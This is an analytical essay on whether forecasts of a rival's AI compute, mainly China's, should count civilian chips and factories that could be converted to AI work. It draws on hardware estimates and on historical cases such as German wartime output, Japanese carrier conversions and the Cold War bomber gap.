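# Convertible Civilian Capacity in Forecasts of Rival AI Capabilities

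## What convertible capacity is and why forecasts leave it out

Governments, think tanks and research groups forecast a rival's strength in artificial intelligence largely from its hardware. They count the AI chips that a country or company owns or can make, estimate how fast the number is growing, and extend the trend. Chips are sensible to count because compute, the processing power available for AI work, limits how large a model a developer can build and how many users it can serve. Chip sales, unlike research talent, also appear in company accounts.

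Forecasts of a rival's AI capabilities usually count only hardware already doing AI work. A rival also has chips that rank videos and target advertisements, factory lines that make phone processors, and memory plants that supply laptops. Convertible capacity is the plant, equipment, chips or staff, now idle or in civilian use, that the rival could move to a priority task without building them from scratch. Most public estimates concern China, but the same question arises about any rival state or company.

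Military planners faced this problem long before AI. A contributor to the journal of the U.S. Naval Institute (1948) wanted American intelligence to estimate the "economic war potential of all nations" to avoid being surprised by a rival's civilian economy. The encyclopedia article *Military Power Potential* later divided a country's military power into forces ready for use and the ability to produce more. Turning that ability into ready forces takes time, and how much a country gains depends on its economy, its motivation and the competence of its administrators. Germany's output of combat munitions was five times as high in 1944 as in 1939, though the increase came from new factories as well as converted ones.

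### Committed, idle, convertible and unbuilt

Committed capacity is capacity that a rival has already assigned to the task in the forecast, so the same capacity can be committed in one forecast and convertible in another. For example, the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that its baseline for Huawei's Ascend AI chips needed at most 20,000 wafer starts a month (silicon discs entering production, the usual measure of a chip factory's capacity) at SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker. SMIC's advanced lines could take about 45,000 by the end of 2025. The other 25,000 or so are convertible in a forecast of Ascend output but committed in a forecast of Chinese phone production.

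Idle capacity is capacity not currently in use, and it can be either committed or convertible. An AI laboratory's own cluster is idle but committed when it sits unused between projects. A half-empty municipal computing centre has idle capacity that may be convertible, and it is easier to convert than a busy centre because no service has to stop.

Capacity that is still to be built should be counted separately. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, found over 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in China, about 20 more in projects with delivery dates, and another 30 that operators have only announced. Adding both kinds of planned capacity to the convertible pool would roughly triple it by including buildings that do not exist. Even a finished building provides no compute until it has chips, which is partly why China has both high vacancy and a shortage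 of AI capacity.

### A toy case

Suppose a rival has 1,000 units of compute. It uses 100 for AI and 900 for civilian services, and its AI units double each year. A forecaster who extends the trend expects 200 AI units in one year and 400 in two. If the rival moves 300 civilian units to AI now, it reaches the two-year forecast immediately, without buying any chips.

Two frictions reduce the gain. Conversion efficiency is a converted unit's output as a share of a purpose-built unit's output. Conversion lag is the time from the decision to switch until the unit produces useful output in the new task. The table shows how each friction affects the same 300 units.

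| Switch of 300 units | AI units after the switch | AI units without it | Years of growth gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate, full efficiency | 400 | 100 | 2.0 |
| Immediate, half efficiency | 250 | 100 | 1.3 |
| One-year lag, full efficiency | 500 | 200 | 1.3 |
| One-year lag, half efficiency | 350 | 200 | 0.8 |

The gain also happens only once. Moving all 900 units would bring the total to 1,000 AI units, an increase equal to a little over three years of growth, and would use up the reserve. The faster the rival's AI capacity is already growing, the less time a given switch saves. If AI units quadrupled every year, the switch in the first row would save one year instead of two.

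Real companies divide their compute in this way, though with smaller reserves. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five best-resourced developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the laboratories inside Google and Meta) together used under half of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. About half of Google's compute goes to its cloud business, and the rest is split between Google DeepMind and internal uses such as recommender systems, the software that chooses what a user sees next. By outside estimates, Meta split its compute about evenly between recommenders and frontier AI, the most capable models of the day, in mid-2025. It shifted sharply towards frontier AI late that year.

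These tentative estimates give a sense of scale. A company that already uses half its chips for frontier AI can at most double its frontier compute by switching the rest. OpenAI's compute has been growing about fourfold a year, and at that pace a doubling equals about six months of growth.

### What an AI chip consists of

An AI chip is a package of several pieces of silicon. In Epoch AI's description, a logic die does the arithmetic, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it store data and feed it to the logic die fast enough to keep it busy. Each HBM stack is made of ordinary memory dies piled on top of one another. The logic die and the HBM both rest on an interposer, usually a slab of silicon with very dense wiring. Nvidia's Blackwell chip joins two large logic dies to eight stacks of HBM.

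No single chip can train a frontier model, so the links between chips matter too. Nvidia links 72 chips in a rack, and Huawei's CloudMatrix system links 384 weaker ones. Data moves much more slowly along these links than inside a chip. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* reports that in a group of eight Nvidia B200s, memory moves 64 terabytes a second in total and the network moves 14.4. Spreading a job over many weak chips sends more of its data over the slower links.

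How much this matters depends on what the chips are used for. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves, and thousands of chips have to stay synchronized throughout. Training also happens in bursts. The demand-side half of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* assumes that a training cluster trains models for about four months of the year, and between runs its chips sit idle or process users' requests.

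Inference is running a finished model to answer those requests, and it goes on all day. In the prefill stage, the model reads the prompt and the chip does mostly arithmetic. In the decode stage, the model writes its answer and the chip spends much of its time fetching numbers from memory. Huawei designed one version of its Ascend 950 to handle prefill with cheaper, slower memory, which saves scarce HBM for the version that does decode.

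### What an H100-equivalent measures

Most forecasters count all these chips in H100-equivalents, a unit named after the Nvidia chip that was the most widely used in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can do each second by the H100's figure, then multiplies by the number of chips. A Google TPUv7 can do about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

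The H100-equivalent measures a chip's arithmetic speed on paper. It leaves out memory, links and software, and it does not reflect whether the chip is plugged in, since Epoch AI counts chips on delivery. Nvidia's H20, which was designed to meet American export rules for China, shows how much the unit can miss. The supply-side half of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts Chinese purchases at about 1.5 million H20s, which come to only 224,000 H100-equivalents, or 15 percent of an H100 each. Yet the H20 has generous memory bandwidth, and ChinaTalk thinks it arguably beats the H100 at inference. The H100 and H200 are a cleaner comparison because they have the same logic die and the same score. The H200 has more and better memory and, as IFP notes, is the superior chip for inference.

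Huawei's estimated output also depends on the measure used. Epoch AI expects the company to produce about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028 using only Chinese-made HBM. The same chips come to 2.8 million H100-equivalents when measured by memory bandwidth.

For training, the error tends to run the other way. ChinaTalk imagines two countries with 2 million H100-equivalents each. One has about 1.55 million chips, including a core of tightly linked frontier chips, and the other has about 7 million, most of them old, weak or built for inference. ChinaTalk argues that only the first can train the next generation of models. The thought experiment has no measurements behind it, but the mechanism is sound, and it matters for conversion because chips in civilian service are often built for inference. A forecaster who adds them up in H100-equivalents will probably overrate them for training and may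 underrate them for inference.

### Why forecasts leave it out

Most forecasts extrapolate from the resources a rival has already committed. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, estimated China's prospects from Huawei's output of AI chips. It assumed Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025, 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, which it considered very aggressive. Even so, it estimated that Huawei's chips would provide only 5 percent of Nvidia's computing power in the first year, 4 percent in the second and 2 percent in the third. This is a reasonable way to forecast Huawei's production, but as a forecast of Chinese AI strength it leaves out chips that Chinese companies already own and use for something else.

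Some forecasts do include conversion at the pace the rival has planned, but they leave out a hurried switch. Epoch AI's outlook for Chinese memory projects that CXMT, the country's largest memory maker, will raise the share of its wafers going to HBM from 9 percent in 2026 to more than 30 percent by 2030.

One well-known forecast, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the *AI 2027* scenario, goes further. It keeps China's share of world compute at around 13 percent through 2027, but has the country pool its chips in a single national effort and devote 90 percent of them to building advanced AI. China's share of the world compute used for that purpose rises from 2 percent to 12, almost entirely because chips are reassigned. The forecast puts the initial share of China's chips devoted to advanced AI at 20 percent in one passage and 40 in another, and only the lower figure fits its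 result. Reaching 90 percent multiplies the committed stock by 4.5 if the starting share is 20 percent, but by only a little over two if it is 40.

Forecasters also class assets by what they do now. Epoch AI's count of Nvidia chips excludes those for self-driving cars and gaming, though some AI practitioners use gaming processors. Dean counts only chips with more than roughly a quarter of an H100's performance. Applied strictly, that rule excludes the H20, and with it some 1.5 million Chinese chips that are good at inference. Some cut-off is necessary, and excluding the weakest chips does no harm. ChinaTalk calculates that a typical microcontroller in a car does about one twenty-thousandth of the arithmetic of a Blackwell chip, so China's enormous output of ordinary chips adds nothing useful. Cut-offs cause problems for mid-range chips, such as older accelerators and cut-down designs.

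Outsiders also rarely observe utilisation, the share of installed chips doing work at a given moment. ChinaTalk's demand-side estimate depends heavily on it. ChinaTalk infers a minimum of 558,000 H100-equivalents from the work that China's AI services appear to need, then divides by the share of the whole fleet that is active. The fleet is 2.8 million if that share is 20 percent, 1.9 million if it is 30 percent, and 5.6 million if it is 10 percent. The 20 percent figure comes from conversations and other people's guesses.

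Official Chinese figures are of limited help because a national average does not show where idle capacity is or what kind of chips it consists of. *全国500座智算中心* ("500 AI computing centres nationwide"), by the Chinese technology publication 赛格大道 (2026), reports that the country had about 3.8 billion chip-hours of AI computing available in 2025 and used 1.4 billion. It also quotes Alibaba's chief executive telling investors that hardly any cards in the company's servers were idle. Both can be true because the idle capacity is in local-government centres that few customers want to use.

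"Idle" has several meanings. At a Shanghai conference in November 2026, the data-centre executive Zheng Zheng distinguished between chips in racks, chips allocated to a customer and chips steadily completing useful work (Yicai Global, *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say*). A chip can be installed and allocated without steadily doing useful work. When *ROSE* (2026) replayed a day of real user traffic on eight Nvidia H800s running a small model, the chips averaged 18.9 percent utilisation, because operators install enough for the busiest minutes. One experiment on eight chips is weak evidence about any national fleet. Owners also can't simply put all their idle chips to use. According to *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters* (2026), research on Alibaba's own clusters found plenty of idle chips in total, but they were scattered across machines,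 lacked matching processors, had poor network positions or were reserved.

### Three views, and where they part

Analysts who accept that the reserve exists still disagree about how to count it in a forecast. Some would start from the whole stock, because a rival's strength includes whatever it could move. Others would count commitments, because the rival may never make the switch and budgets, orders and assigned chips are firmer evidence. A third group looks at the scarcest input, which caps output however plentiful the others are. Epoch AI takes this approach to Huawei, whose 2026 production is limited by high-bandwidth memory (HBM). On that view, turning more phone-chip lines over to Ascend would add little until the memory supply grew.

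They differ on four questions. The first is speed, or whether the conversion lag is weeks or years. The second is usability, which depends on conversion efficiency, or how much a chip or factory line built for one purpose can produce when used for another. The third is willingness, or whether the people who would have to order a switch would accept the loss of revenue and public services. The fourth is visibility, or whether outsiders would see indicators of a switch (events more likely if one is under way than if it is not) early enough to have any warning time before the rival gets useful output from it.

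## The case for counting civilian capacity as a rival's strength

The case for counting a rival's civilian capacity as part of its strength is that a country's arms production in a given year reflects what its leaders have chosen to make. A forecaster who treats that figure as a ceiling assumes that they will keep making the same choice. After a defeat or a scare, leaders often choose differently, and output then exceeds levels that the earlier figures seemed to rule out. Dean's forecast applies this reasoning to chips when it has China devote 90 percent of them to a single use.

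Supporters of the view draw most of their evidence from countries that misjudged an enemy. These cases are harder to use than they look, because an enemy's output can also exceed forecasts through new factories, imports, conquered territory and longer hours. A forecaster who had carefully counted every civilian plant would still have missed those.

### Germany, 1942 to 1944

Early in the war Allied analysts believed that Germany had no economic reserves left. In *After The Air Raids*, an excerpt from his 1981 memoirs, the economist John Kenneth Galbraith recalled that Americans called the German economy a "tightly stretched drum" and the British called it a "taut string". If civilians were already living on the minimum and factories were producing the maximum, Germany could not make up for anything that bombers destroyed. Galbraith connected the belief with a wartime myth of ruthless Nazi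 competence. Better photographs would not have corrected the belief, because a factory working one shift looks much like one working three. When he examined the remains of an engine plant near Cologne in 1945, he realised how little anyone could learn from inspection alone.

Production before 1942 showed little sign of a reserve either. German aircraft output was only 13 percent higher in 1941 than in 1940, as the historian MacKenzie notes, and output of automatic weapons fell. In February 1942 Hitler made Albert Speer his armaments minister. The ministry's index of arms output, set at 100 for the month Speer took over, reached 230 two years later and 330 in July 1944, according to *Disintegration*, a chapter of Adam Tooze's *The Wages of Destruction* (2006).

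The last jump came just after the Allies' heaviest bombing of the aircraft industry up to that point, in February 1944. The leaders of Germany's aircraft programme expected to lose half of scheduled fighter output for about two and a half months. Instead, production of single-engine fighters rose by 30 percent in March and had tripled by September, according to Caltech's Engineering and Science Monthly. Managers had repaired the least damaged plants quickly, added shifts and offered extra rations to people who worked long hours.

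The American government set up the United States Strategic Bombing Survey in November 1944 to measure what the bombing of Germany had achieved. Its *Summary Report (European War)* (1945), based on captured production records and interrogations of most of the surviving leadership, found that German industry had worked with a good deal of slack, contrary to the wartime picture of a fully stretched economy. German arms production in 1940 and 1941 was generally below Britain's, and in September 1941 Hitler was so sure he had beaten the Soviet Union that he ordered large cuts in war production. Much of German industry worked a single shift throughout the war, fewer women entered industry than in the First World War, and the average working week was shorter than in Britain. The Survey attributed the threefold rise in arms production under Speer more to better industrial efficiency than to general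 mobilisation, and took the size of the rise as a sign of how little the country had mobilised before.

The 1943 raids on Germany's ball-bearing plants show how slack in its economy protected war production. About half of Germany's bearings came from plants around Schweinfurt, and by September, after the first raid, output there had fallen to 35 percent of its earlier level. *War of attrition* (Harrison and Voth 2025) cites the U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey's finding that the attacks had no measurable effect on essential war production. Germany had held more bearings than it needed, and its planners could send the remaining supply to the most important users.

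Tooze rejects most of the Survey's story. In *Chartbook Newsletter 25* he argues that Nazi Germany's resources were far more constrained than people generally imagine, and that the country produced about as many weapons as one would expect from its prewar industry. On his account, Speer's "armaments miracle" was largely propaganda. He finds it inexplicable that the Allied interrogators of 1945 believed the story and chose Speer's deputy, Karl Otto Saur, as one of their chief sources. Saur credited the fighter surge of 1944 to a revolution in factory methods under the Fighter Staff, the emergency committee that took over aircraft production that February. Tooze points out that the simplest fighter took six months to make, so nothing the committee did could have had its full effect before August. The Air Ministry had already gained about 560,000 workers during 1943 and begun expanding engine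 production.

The methods of 1944 were also brutal, and some of the apparent efficiency in the output figures came from forced labour. The normal week in aircraft plants was 72 hours. Employers used prisoners of war, foreign workers held by force and concentration camp inmates, including Jews deported from Hungary. At least 20,000 people died in the Flossenbürg camp and its satellites, where some prisoners made parts for Messerschmitt fighters.

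Other historians have challenged the index itself. Scherner and Streb (2016), in *The Mirage of the German Armament Miracle in World War II*, revised the output and productivity series and found continuous expansion with no break in 1942, when Speer took office. Harrison and Voth accept part of this criticism. They say the index was designed to flatter Speer, hid occupied Europe's contribution, and emphasised large weapons while quality and reliability fell. They still regard the growth as real to a considerable extent, and they agree with the Survey on one important point, that the economy kept considerable slack until 1944.

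The dispute over machinery bears most directly on conversion because it concerns whether Germany had a reserve of idle tools or was still buying new ones during the war. The Survey estimated that by the end of the war Germany had more machine tools per worker than the United States, but it considered the stock unproductive because firms had hoarded general-purpose tools as a hedge against inflation. Ristuccia and Tooze (2013), in *Machine tools and mass production in the armaments boom*, compared official German tool counts with surveys by an American trade magazine. They found that the two countries used similar types of machine in different proportions, and that Germany had converged on the American mix by 1945. They also found that investment in new machines contributed more to growth in Germany than in the United States.

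Ristuccia and Tooze's index of German metalworking output, with 1929 as 100, rose from 160 in 1939 to 325 in 1944. Employment grew by about 35 percent over those years and output per worker by about half, which together roughly account for the doubling. The extra workers were largely foreign. Harrison and Voth report that by 1944 one in five civilian workers in German industry, transport and agriculture came from abroad. Some of the plant was also new, since a third of West Germany's industrial assets by value were less than five years old in 1945.

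Conversion may still have contributed to the rise in arms output. Metalworking output grew by about 70 percent between 1941 and 1944, while the arms index roughly tripled from early 1941 to its peak. The comparison is loose, because it sets growth between yearly averages against growth from a low month to a high one, and because Speer's statisticians made the index look better than it should have. Even so, the gap is wide enough to suggest that many metalworking firms moved from other goods to weapons. Some capacity, though, only moved from one weapon to another. Speer told journalists in June 1944 that aircraft production had recovered so quickly because his ministry had brought in capacity from the tank industry. Tooze told the historian Laurence Rees that Speer shifted resources between priority programmes in this way for years, so that each favoured weapon in turn set records. These shifts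 redirected committed capacity, so a forecaster of total arms output should not count them as a gain.

Tooze's account undermines the idea of a large idle reserve that Speer put to use, but it also offers an argument for counting civilian capacity that the Survey doesn't. If arms production in both Germany and Britain ended up about where their prewar industrial strength would have suggested, an analyst in 1941 would have forecast it better from the whole industrial economy than from that year's arms output. Germany took more than two years and several million foreign workers to reach that level.

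### Soviet tractor works and Soviet tanks

German planners made a larger mistake about the Soviet Union. According to Megargee's *Rejecting Catastrophe*, they believed that the Red Army had 2 million men, when it had over 5 million on the day of the invasion. They estimated that it had about 10,000 tanks, but it had more than 20,000, though many were obsolete or awaiting repair. In August 1941 Franz Halder, the army's chief of staff, wrote that the Germans had underestimated the "Russian colossus".

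Weak evidence was only part of the problem. Heinz Guderian, the German tank general, had put the number of Soviet tanks at 10,000 in a 1937 book. He wrote after the war that intelligence reports of the time spoke of 17,000, and that the chief of the general staff and the censor had both objected even to the lower number. Megargee can explain the planners' wider assumptions only by racist attitudes towards the Soviets and overconfidence after earlier victories. The planners also overestimated the Soviet units stationed near the border by 30 to 50 percent, and so expected to destroy most of the army there.

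The tractor works of the 1930s seem to be the missing explanation for the tanks. The Soviet state built enormous plants at Stalingrad, Kharkov and Chelyabinsk, which American engineers helped design. A plant that assembles heavy tracked vehicles has much of what a tank maker needs, including large presses, foundries, cranes and workers used to engines and tracks. Chelyabinsk also had explicit mobilisation plans. According to *Chelyabinsk Tractor Plant. Tanks and aliens*, on the Russian website Military Review, these covered first an experimental plant and then every building, and the technical director or chief engineer had to keep the equipment meant for war production in working order. In late 1934 the managers prepared to make the T-28 tank from drawings to be sent from Leningrad.

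Even so, conversion explains little of what surprised the Germans in June 1941. Most of the Red Army's tanks had come from dedicated tank factories, above all in Leningrad and Kharkov. *The largest convertibles ever*, from the online history of European technology Inventing Europe, calls the belief that tractor lines could be converted quickly somewhat exaggerated and describes tank manufacturing as generally a separate industry. Key Military's *From Tractors to Tanks* likewise says that the Stalingrad works began as a tractor plant and that tanks were a later consideration. So the Germans had mainly failed to count committed capacity, meaning weapons that already existed and factories that already made them.

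The tractor works mattered more once the war had begun. In 1940 the government ordered the Stalingrad plant to make the T-34 medium tank, but the plant's first tanks reached the army only in 1941. It built about 1,250 that year, roughly two fifths of that year's T-34s. Chelyabinsk became the centre of Soviet heavy-tank production after the government moved machinery and workers there from Leningrad and Kharkov, ahead of the German advance. Its buildings, power supply and tractor workforce were convertible capacity, but many of the tools and much of the expertise came from tank and engine plants elsewhere. A forecaster who had counted the tractor works as ready-made tank factories would have been wrong in 1940 but closer to right by 1942.

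Inventing Europe notes that American policymakers later used the story of Soviet convertible factories to justify Cold War embargoes, although the factories had provided less capacity, and more slowly, than was commonly believed.

### Ships designed to become something else

Japan's navy is the clearest example of planned conversion, which diplomats had tried to prevent. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the warships of Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy. Article XIV also barred them from preparing merchant ships in peacetime for conversion into warships, except for strengthening decks to carry guns of up to 6 inches in calibre. The drafters evidently thought that a merchant ship with the right hull could upset the naval balance just as a warship could.

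The same treaty allowed a different kind of conversion. Each country could make two aircraft carriers out of large warships it would otherwise have had to scrap, as long as it stayed within its total carrier tonnage. The United States converted the *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, and Japan converted the *Akagi* and *Kaga*. These ships surprised nobody, because every signatory had agreed to the conversions and could watch the work.

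Japan had a tight limit on carriers, so in the 1930s its navy built submarine tenders, ships that supply submarines at sea, to a design that shipyards could quickly convert into light carriers. Tenders did not count as carriers, and the clause on merchant ships did not cover them because they belonged to the navy. Two became the *Zuihō* and *Shōhō*, and a third, the *Taigei*, became the *Ryūhō*.

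After Japan left the treaty system at the end of 1936, its navy turned to liners. It paid 60 percent of the cost of two large passenger ships, the *Kashiwara Maru* and *Izumo Maru*, in exchange for extra height between decks, greater fuel capacity and room for aircraft lifts. The navy took over both ships in early 1941, before either had carried a passenger, and they entered service in mid-1942 as the carriers *Jun'yō* and *Hiyō*.

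Every carrier that joined the Japanese fleet between the attack on Pearl Harbor and March 1944 had begun as another kind of ship. Japan badly needed these conversions after it lost four of its best carriers at Midway in June 1942. An American analyst who counted only the ships being built as carriers in 1941 would have expected almost no new carriers in that period.

The converted ships were less capable than purpose-built ones. The *Jun'yō* carried about 48 aircraft in regular use, two thirds as many as the purpose-built *Shōkaku*, and was some nine knots slower. Several smaller liner conversions were so slow that the navy used them mainly to ferry aircraft. Designing a ship for later conversion did not guarantee that the work would be quick, either. Converting the *Ryūhō* took about eleven months, partly because the yard had to replace the ship's unreliable diesel engines and partly because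 an American bomb hit the ship in dock in April 1942.

The case is a better example of preparation than of surprise, because analysts who knew what to look for could find the capacity even when they got the details wrong. The American navy had studied liner conversions and knew that the idea was feasible. American codebreakers also detected the *Shōhō* before the Battle of the Coral Sea in May 1942, although they misread its name as *Ryukaku*. American aircraft sank it on its first combat operation.

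China now applies a similar policy to ferries, and many estimates of its ability to invade Taiwan include them. In 2015 the government approved technical standards that require builders of several kinds of new civilian ship, including vehicle ferries, to meet military needs. Thomas Shugart, a former American submarine officer, calculated in 2021 that China's civilian vehicle ferries and car carriers, counting those registered in Hong Kong, displaced roughly three times as much as the navy's amphibious ships. Including them can therefore make the fleet appear about four times as large. But tonnage overstates their usefulness in an assault, since most ferries need a working port. Some have new ramps that let amphibious vehicles drive directly into the sea, and Chinese forces have practised with them. The ferries are easy to observe, but analysts disagree about how efficiently they could be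 converted to military use.

### Russian missiles after 2022

In October 2022 Ukraine's defence minister, Oleksii Reznikov, published a count of Russia's modern long-range missiles. By his count, Russia had 609 left of the 1,844 it had when the invasion began. That autumn the British defence ministry pointed to wreckage of an old cruise missile, designed to carry a nuclear warhead, that Russia had apparently fired with ballast inside, and interpreted it as a sign that stocks were running down.

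Reznikov's figures imply that Russia had used about 160 missiles a month. At that rate, the remaining 609 would have lasted until early February 2023. This holds only if Russia made few new missiles, and production was what outsiders knew least about. Evidence against that assumption soon appeared, when the research group Conflict Armament Research examined fragments of Kh-101 cruise missiles that hit Kyiv in November 2022. Markings showed that Russia had finished one of them no earlier than October, within weeks of firing it.

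Later reports described rising output. By one widely repeated estimate, Russia made 56 Kh-101s in 2021 and 420 in 2023. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, reported in early 2024 that Russia had about 50 Iskander ballistic missiles at the start of 2023 and was making six a month. By the start of 2024, they said, it had nearly 200 in stock despite regular use. Outsiders can't check these figures against factory records, but the continued strikes make it hard to doubt that output rose.

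The officials of 2022 were partly right. Russia's prewar missile stock did shrink, and even 420 Kh-101s a year is only 35 a month, far below the rate at which Russia fired that stock. Russia filled much of the gap with cheap drones of Iranian design. The officials' mistake was to infer from the shrinking stock that Russia would soon run out of missiles.

Very little of the recovery was conversion from civilian work. Missile plants added shifts and ran around the clock. Those that went from one shift to three were using idle capacity, as German engine factories could have done in 1941. Idle machine-hours are convertible only if the plants can find the workers and parts to use them. President Putin said in early 2024 that the defence industry had gained 520,000 jobs in a year and a half. Satellite images showed new construction at sites that make solid rocket fuel, Russian buyers obtained Western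 electronics and Chinese machine tools through intermediaries, and North Korea supplied ballistic missiles. Drone production came closer to conversion. In 2023 Russian television showed workers assembling Lancet attack drones in a former shopping centre in Izhevsk, though the tools and components had to come from elsewhere.

### What the cases have in common

Allied planners in 1941 wrongly assumed that German factories were already producing all they could, and officials in 2022 gave too little weight to how much more Russian factories could produce. Both countries had machines that stood idle for part of the day. AI chips can also sit partly idle, and their owner can raise output more easily than a German factory manager could, because chips do not need a second shift of workers.

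A rival's ability to convert civilian capacity depends more on preparation than on the size of its civilian economy. Japan's converted carriers came from a few hulls that the navy had chosen and partly paid for in advance, and the rest of the merchant fleet was of little use for conversion. At Chelyabinsk, engineers had to keep specific equipment ready. A government that wants this option has to pay for features that a commercial owner wouldn't buy, such as extra deck height in a liner. The equivalent in AI would be a data centre for video or shopping with much faster links between its chips than those services need. Such features give a forecaster a reason to count a civilian asset that has them at close to full value and other assets at almost nothing.

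The outcomes also depended on inputs that no count of civilian plant would have included. Germany seized labour and materials abroad, the Soviet Union moved whole tank factories east, and Russia imported machine tools and missiles. This is a problem for supporters of the view, because although the surprises were real, converting civilian plant explains only part of each one. It explains most of the Japanese case, a modest and disputed share of the German one, and very little of the Russian case or the initial Soviet surprise. Their broader claim that a state's whole economy, not its current military output, sets its potential holds up better.

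These cases are also a biased sample. People remember them because they ended in surprise, and interested parties shaped several of the accounts. Speer wanted to protect his reputation, and the Soviet Union promoted a patriotic legend. Reserves that stayed in civilian use left no comparable stories. Overestimates are also easier to forget, although there are known examples, such as American officials' overestimates of Soviet bombers and missiles in the 1950s. If twenty states held large reserves and four converted them, the true rate would be one in five, but a historian who collected only surprises would find four reserves that became weapons and none that did not. The cases can show that civilian capacity sometimes becomes military strength, but a forecaster who wants to know how often also needs to count the reserves that stayed civilian.

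## The case for counting only what has been committed

People who would count only committed capacity rely heavily on two episodes in the 1950s, when American analysts forecast large numbers of Soviet weapons that the Soviet Union chose not to build. They argue that a factory has many possible uses, so an analyst who converts floor space into a number of weapons is guessing what a government will decide as well as estimating what its factories could produce.

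Intelligence officers distinguish a rival's capability (what it could do) from its intention (what it plans to do). Many prefer to judge capability, because outsiders can count tanks without knowing what a government plans to do with them, and those plans can change overnight. This works for weapons that already exist, but less well for weapons a rival might build over the next three years, because how many it builds depends on what its leaders decide in the meantime.

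Analysts can also infer a rival's intentions from its capabilities without noticing. The CIA's *Watching the Bear*, on the agency's study of the Soviet Union, describes a memorandum of August 1950, two months into the Korean War, in which CIA analysts inferred Soviet intentions largely from Soviet capabilities. They wrote that Soviet readiness for war strongly suggested that Soviet leaders would feel justified in taking a substantial risk of war that year.

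### The bomber gap

American analysts knew very little about Soviet factories. According to the history site Weapons and Warfare, a commission set up in 1953 found that the best information on Soviet plants and bases came from German maps from the Second World War, which covered only the land west of the Urals. Analysts therefore paid close attention to the few things the Soviet government let foreigners see.

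*The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, a CIA history that reprints the secret estimates of the period, reports that at a 1955 air display the Soviet air force flew the same 10 Bison jet bombers past the stand more than once in different formations. Observers thought they had seen at least 20, and they inferred a fleet of up to 40 because some of any air force's planes are always under repair. The 10 aircraft were probably every Bison in existence. A second heavy bomber, the turboprop Bear, appeared the same year.

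To forecast the fleet several years ahead, analysts studied the factories. The CIA estimated the size of individual Soviet aircraft plants, including the one that built the Bison, in *Estimated Floorspace of Moscow/Fili Airframe Plant No. 23*. Floor space limits output. If a hall has room for 20 bombers and each spends two months there, the plant can finish at most 10 a month. Output of a new model starts well below that limit and rises as workers gain practice, so analysts also assumed a rate of increase. In mid-1956 the CIA's *Quarterly Estimate of the Production of Aircraft in the Sino-Soviet Bloc* described new Soviet models as advancing along an "estimated production acceleration curve". Adding up the monthly output along such a curve gives a forecast of the whole fleet. But the analysts had to assume how steeply output would rise, how many plants would take part and how long they would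 keep producing, all of which depended on Soviet decisions.

In January 1957 the American intelligence agencies issued a joint forecast, *Soviet Gross Capabilities for Attack on the Continental US in Mid-1960*. They expected the Soviet Union to have 500 Bison and 300 Bear heavy bombers by mid-1960. They cited the growing number of bomber regiments, the replacement of piston-engined bombers, the arrival of the two new types and signs of in-flight refuelling, but no count of heavy bombers leaving a factory. They thought the Soviet aircraft industry could build that many if it gave heavy bombers a larger share of its plants, and that Soviet leaders would want that many until long-range missiles were ready.

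The Army's intelligence chief objected in a footnote to the forecast of 500 Bisons by mid-1960. The Soviet Union had about 40 in October 1956 and was making two or three a month. To reach 500, it would have to average more than 10 a month, and factories making other aircraft would soon have to switch to Bisons, which nobody had seen them begin to do. The Army proposed a range of 180 to 500, with the low end based on the current rate of production.

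The other agencies believed they were forecasting a probable Soviet force, not a worst case. They had explicitly excluded the largest force the Soviet Union could build in an all-out effort. Their main error was therefore about Soviet intentions, even though the estimate's title referred to capabilities.

| Forecast made | Forecast for | Heavy bombers |
|---|---|---|
| 1954 | mid-1959 | about 100 (jets only) |
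| March 1956 | mid-1959 | 700 |
| January 1957 | mid-1960 | 800 |
| January 1957, Army dissent | mid-1960 | 420 to 800 |
| Later in 1957 | 1960 | 400 to 600, with tankers |
| 1958 | mid-1960 | 100 to 200, with tankers |

The Soviet Union built fewer than 100 Bisons and kept about 100 Bears in service through the Cold War. The 1954 forecast, made before the air display, was the most accurate on jet bombers. Even the low end of the Army's range was about twice the actual number, because the Soviet Union stopped making Bisons and had never made Bears as fast as the Army believed. So a forecaster who extends current output can also overestimate, since governments cancel programmes.

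American U-2 spy planes photographed nine Soviet long-range bomber bases in July 1956, and there were no Bisons at any of them, according to the C&E Museum's *Metz, France*. That November the CIA began issuing new Bison production figures based on the photographs. Two months later the agencies still forecast 500 Bisons, which suggests that they gave more weight to what they thought Soviet leaders needed than to evidence of what factories were making. The services also disagreed about the later 1957 forecast of 400 to 600 aircraft. The Air Force insisted that all of them were bombers, the Army thought the figures too high, and the Navy accepted only the bottom of the range.

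By 1958 the CIA and the other agencies had identified only one Bison factory. Its output had peaked at three or four bombers a month in the summer of 1957 and then fallen. It had built about 85 by April 1958. *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster* showed White House staff how far the forecast for 1960 had dropped in a year.

The forecast fell because analysts had changed their minds about what Soviet leaders wanted, not because they had become more pessimistic about Soviet industry. In 1958 the agencies noted that some bomber plants had expanded their floor space by 20 to 30 percent. They had no doubt that the Soviets could have 500 or 600 heavy bombers and tankers in service by mid-1963 "should they desire" so many, but thought 200 or 300 more likely. Soviet leaders seemed to be dissatisfied with both aircraft and gaining confidence in their missiles.

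### The missile gap

American analysts' next overestimate concerned intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which can carry a nuclear warhead from one continent to another. The Soviet Union announced a successful ICBM test in August 1957 and launched the first satellite, Sputnik, that October. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, then exaggerated the country's missile production, saying in November 1959 that one factory had produced more than 250 ICBMs in a year.

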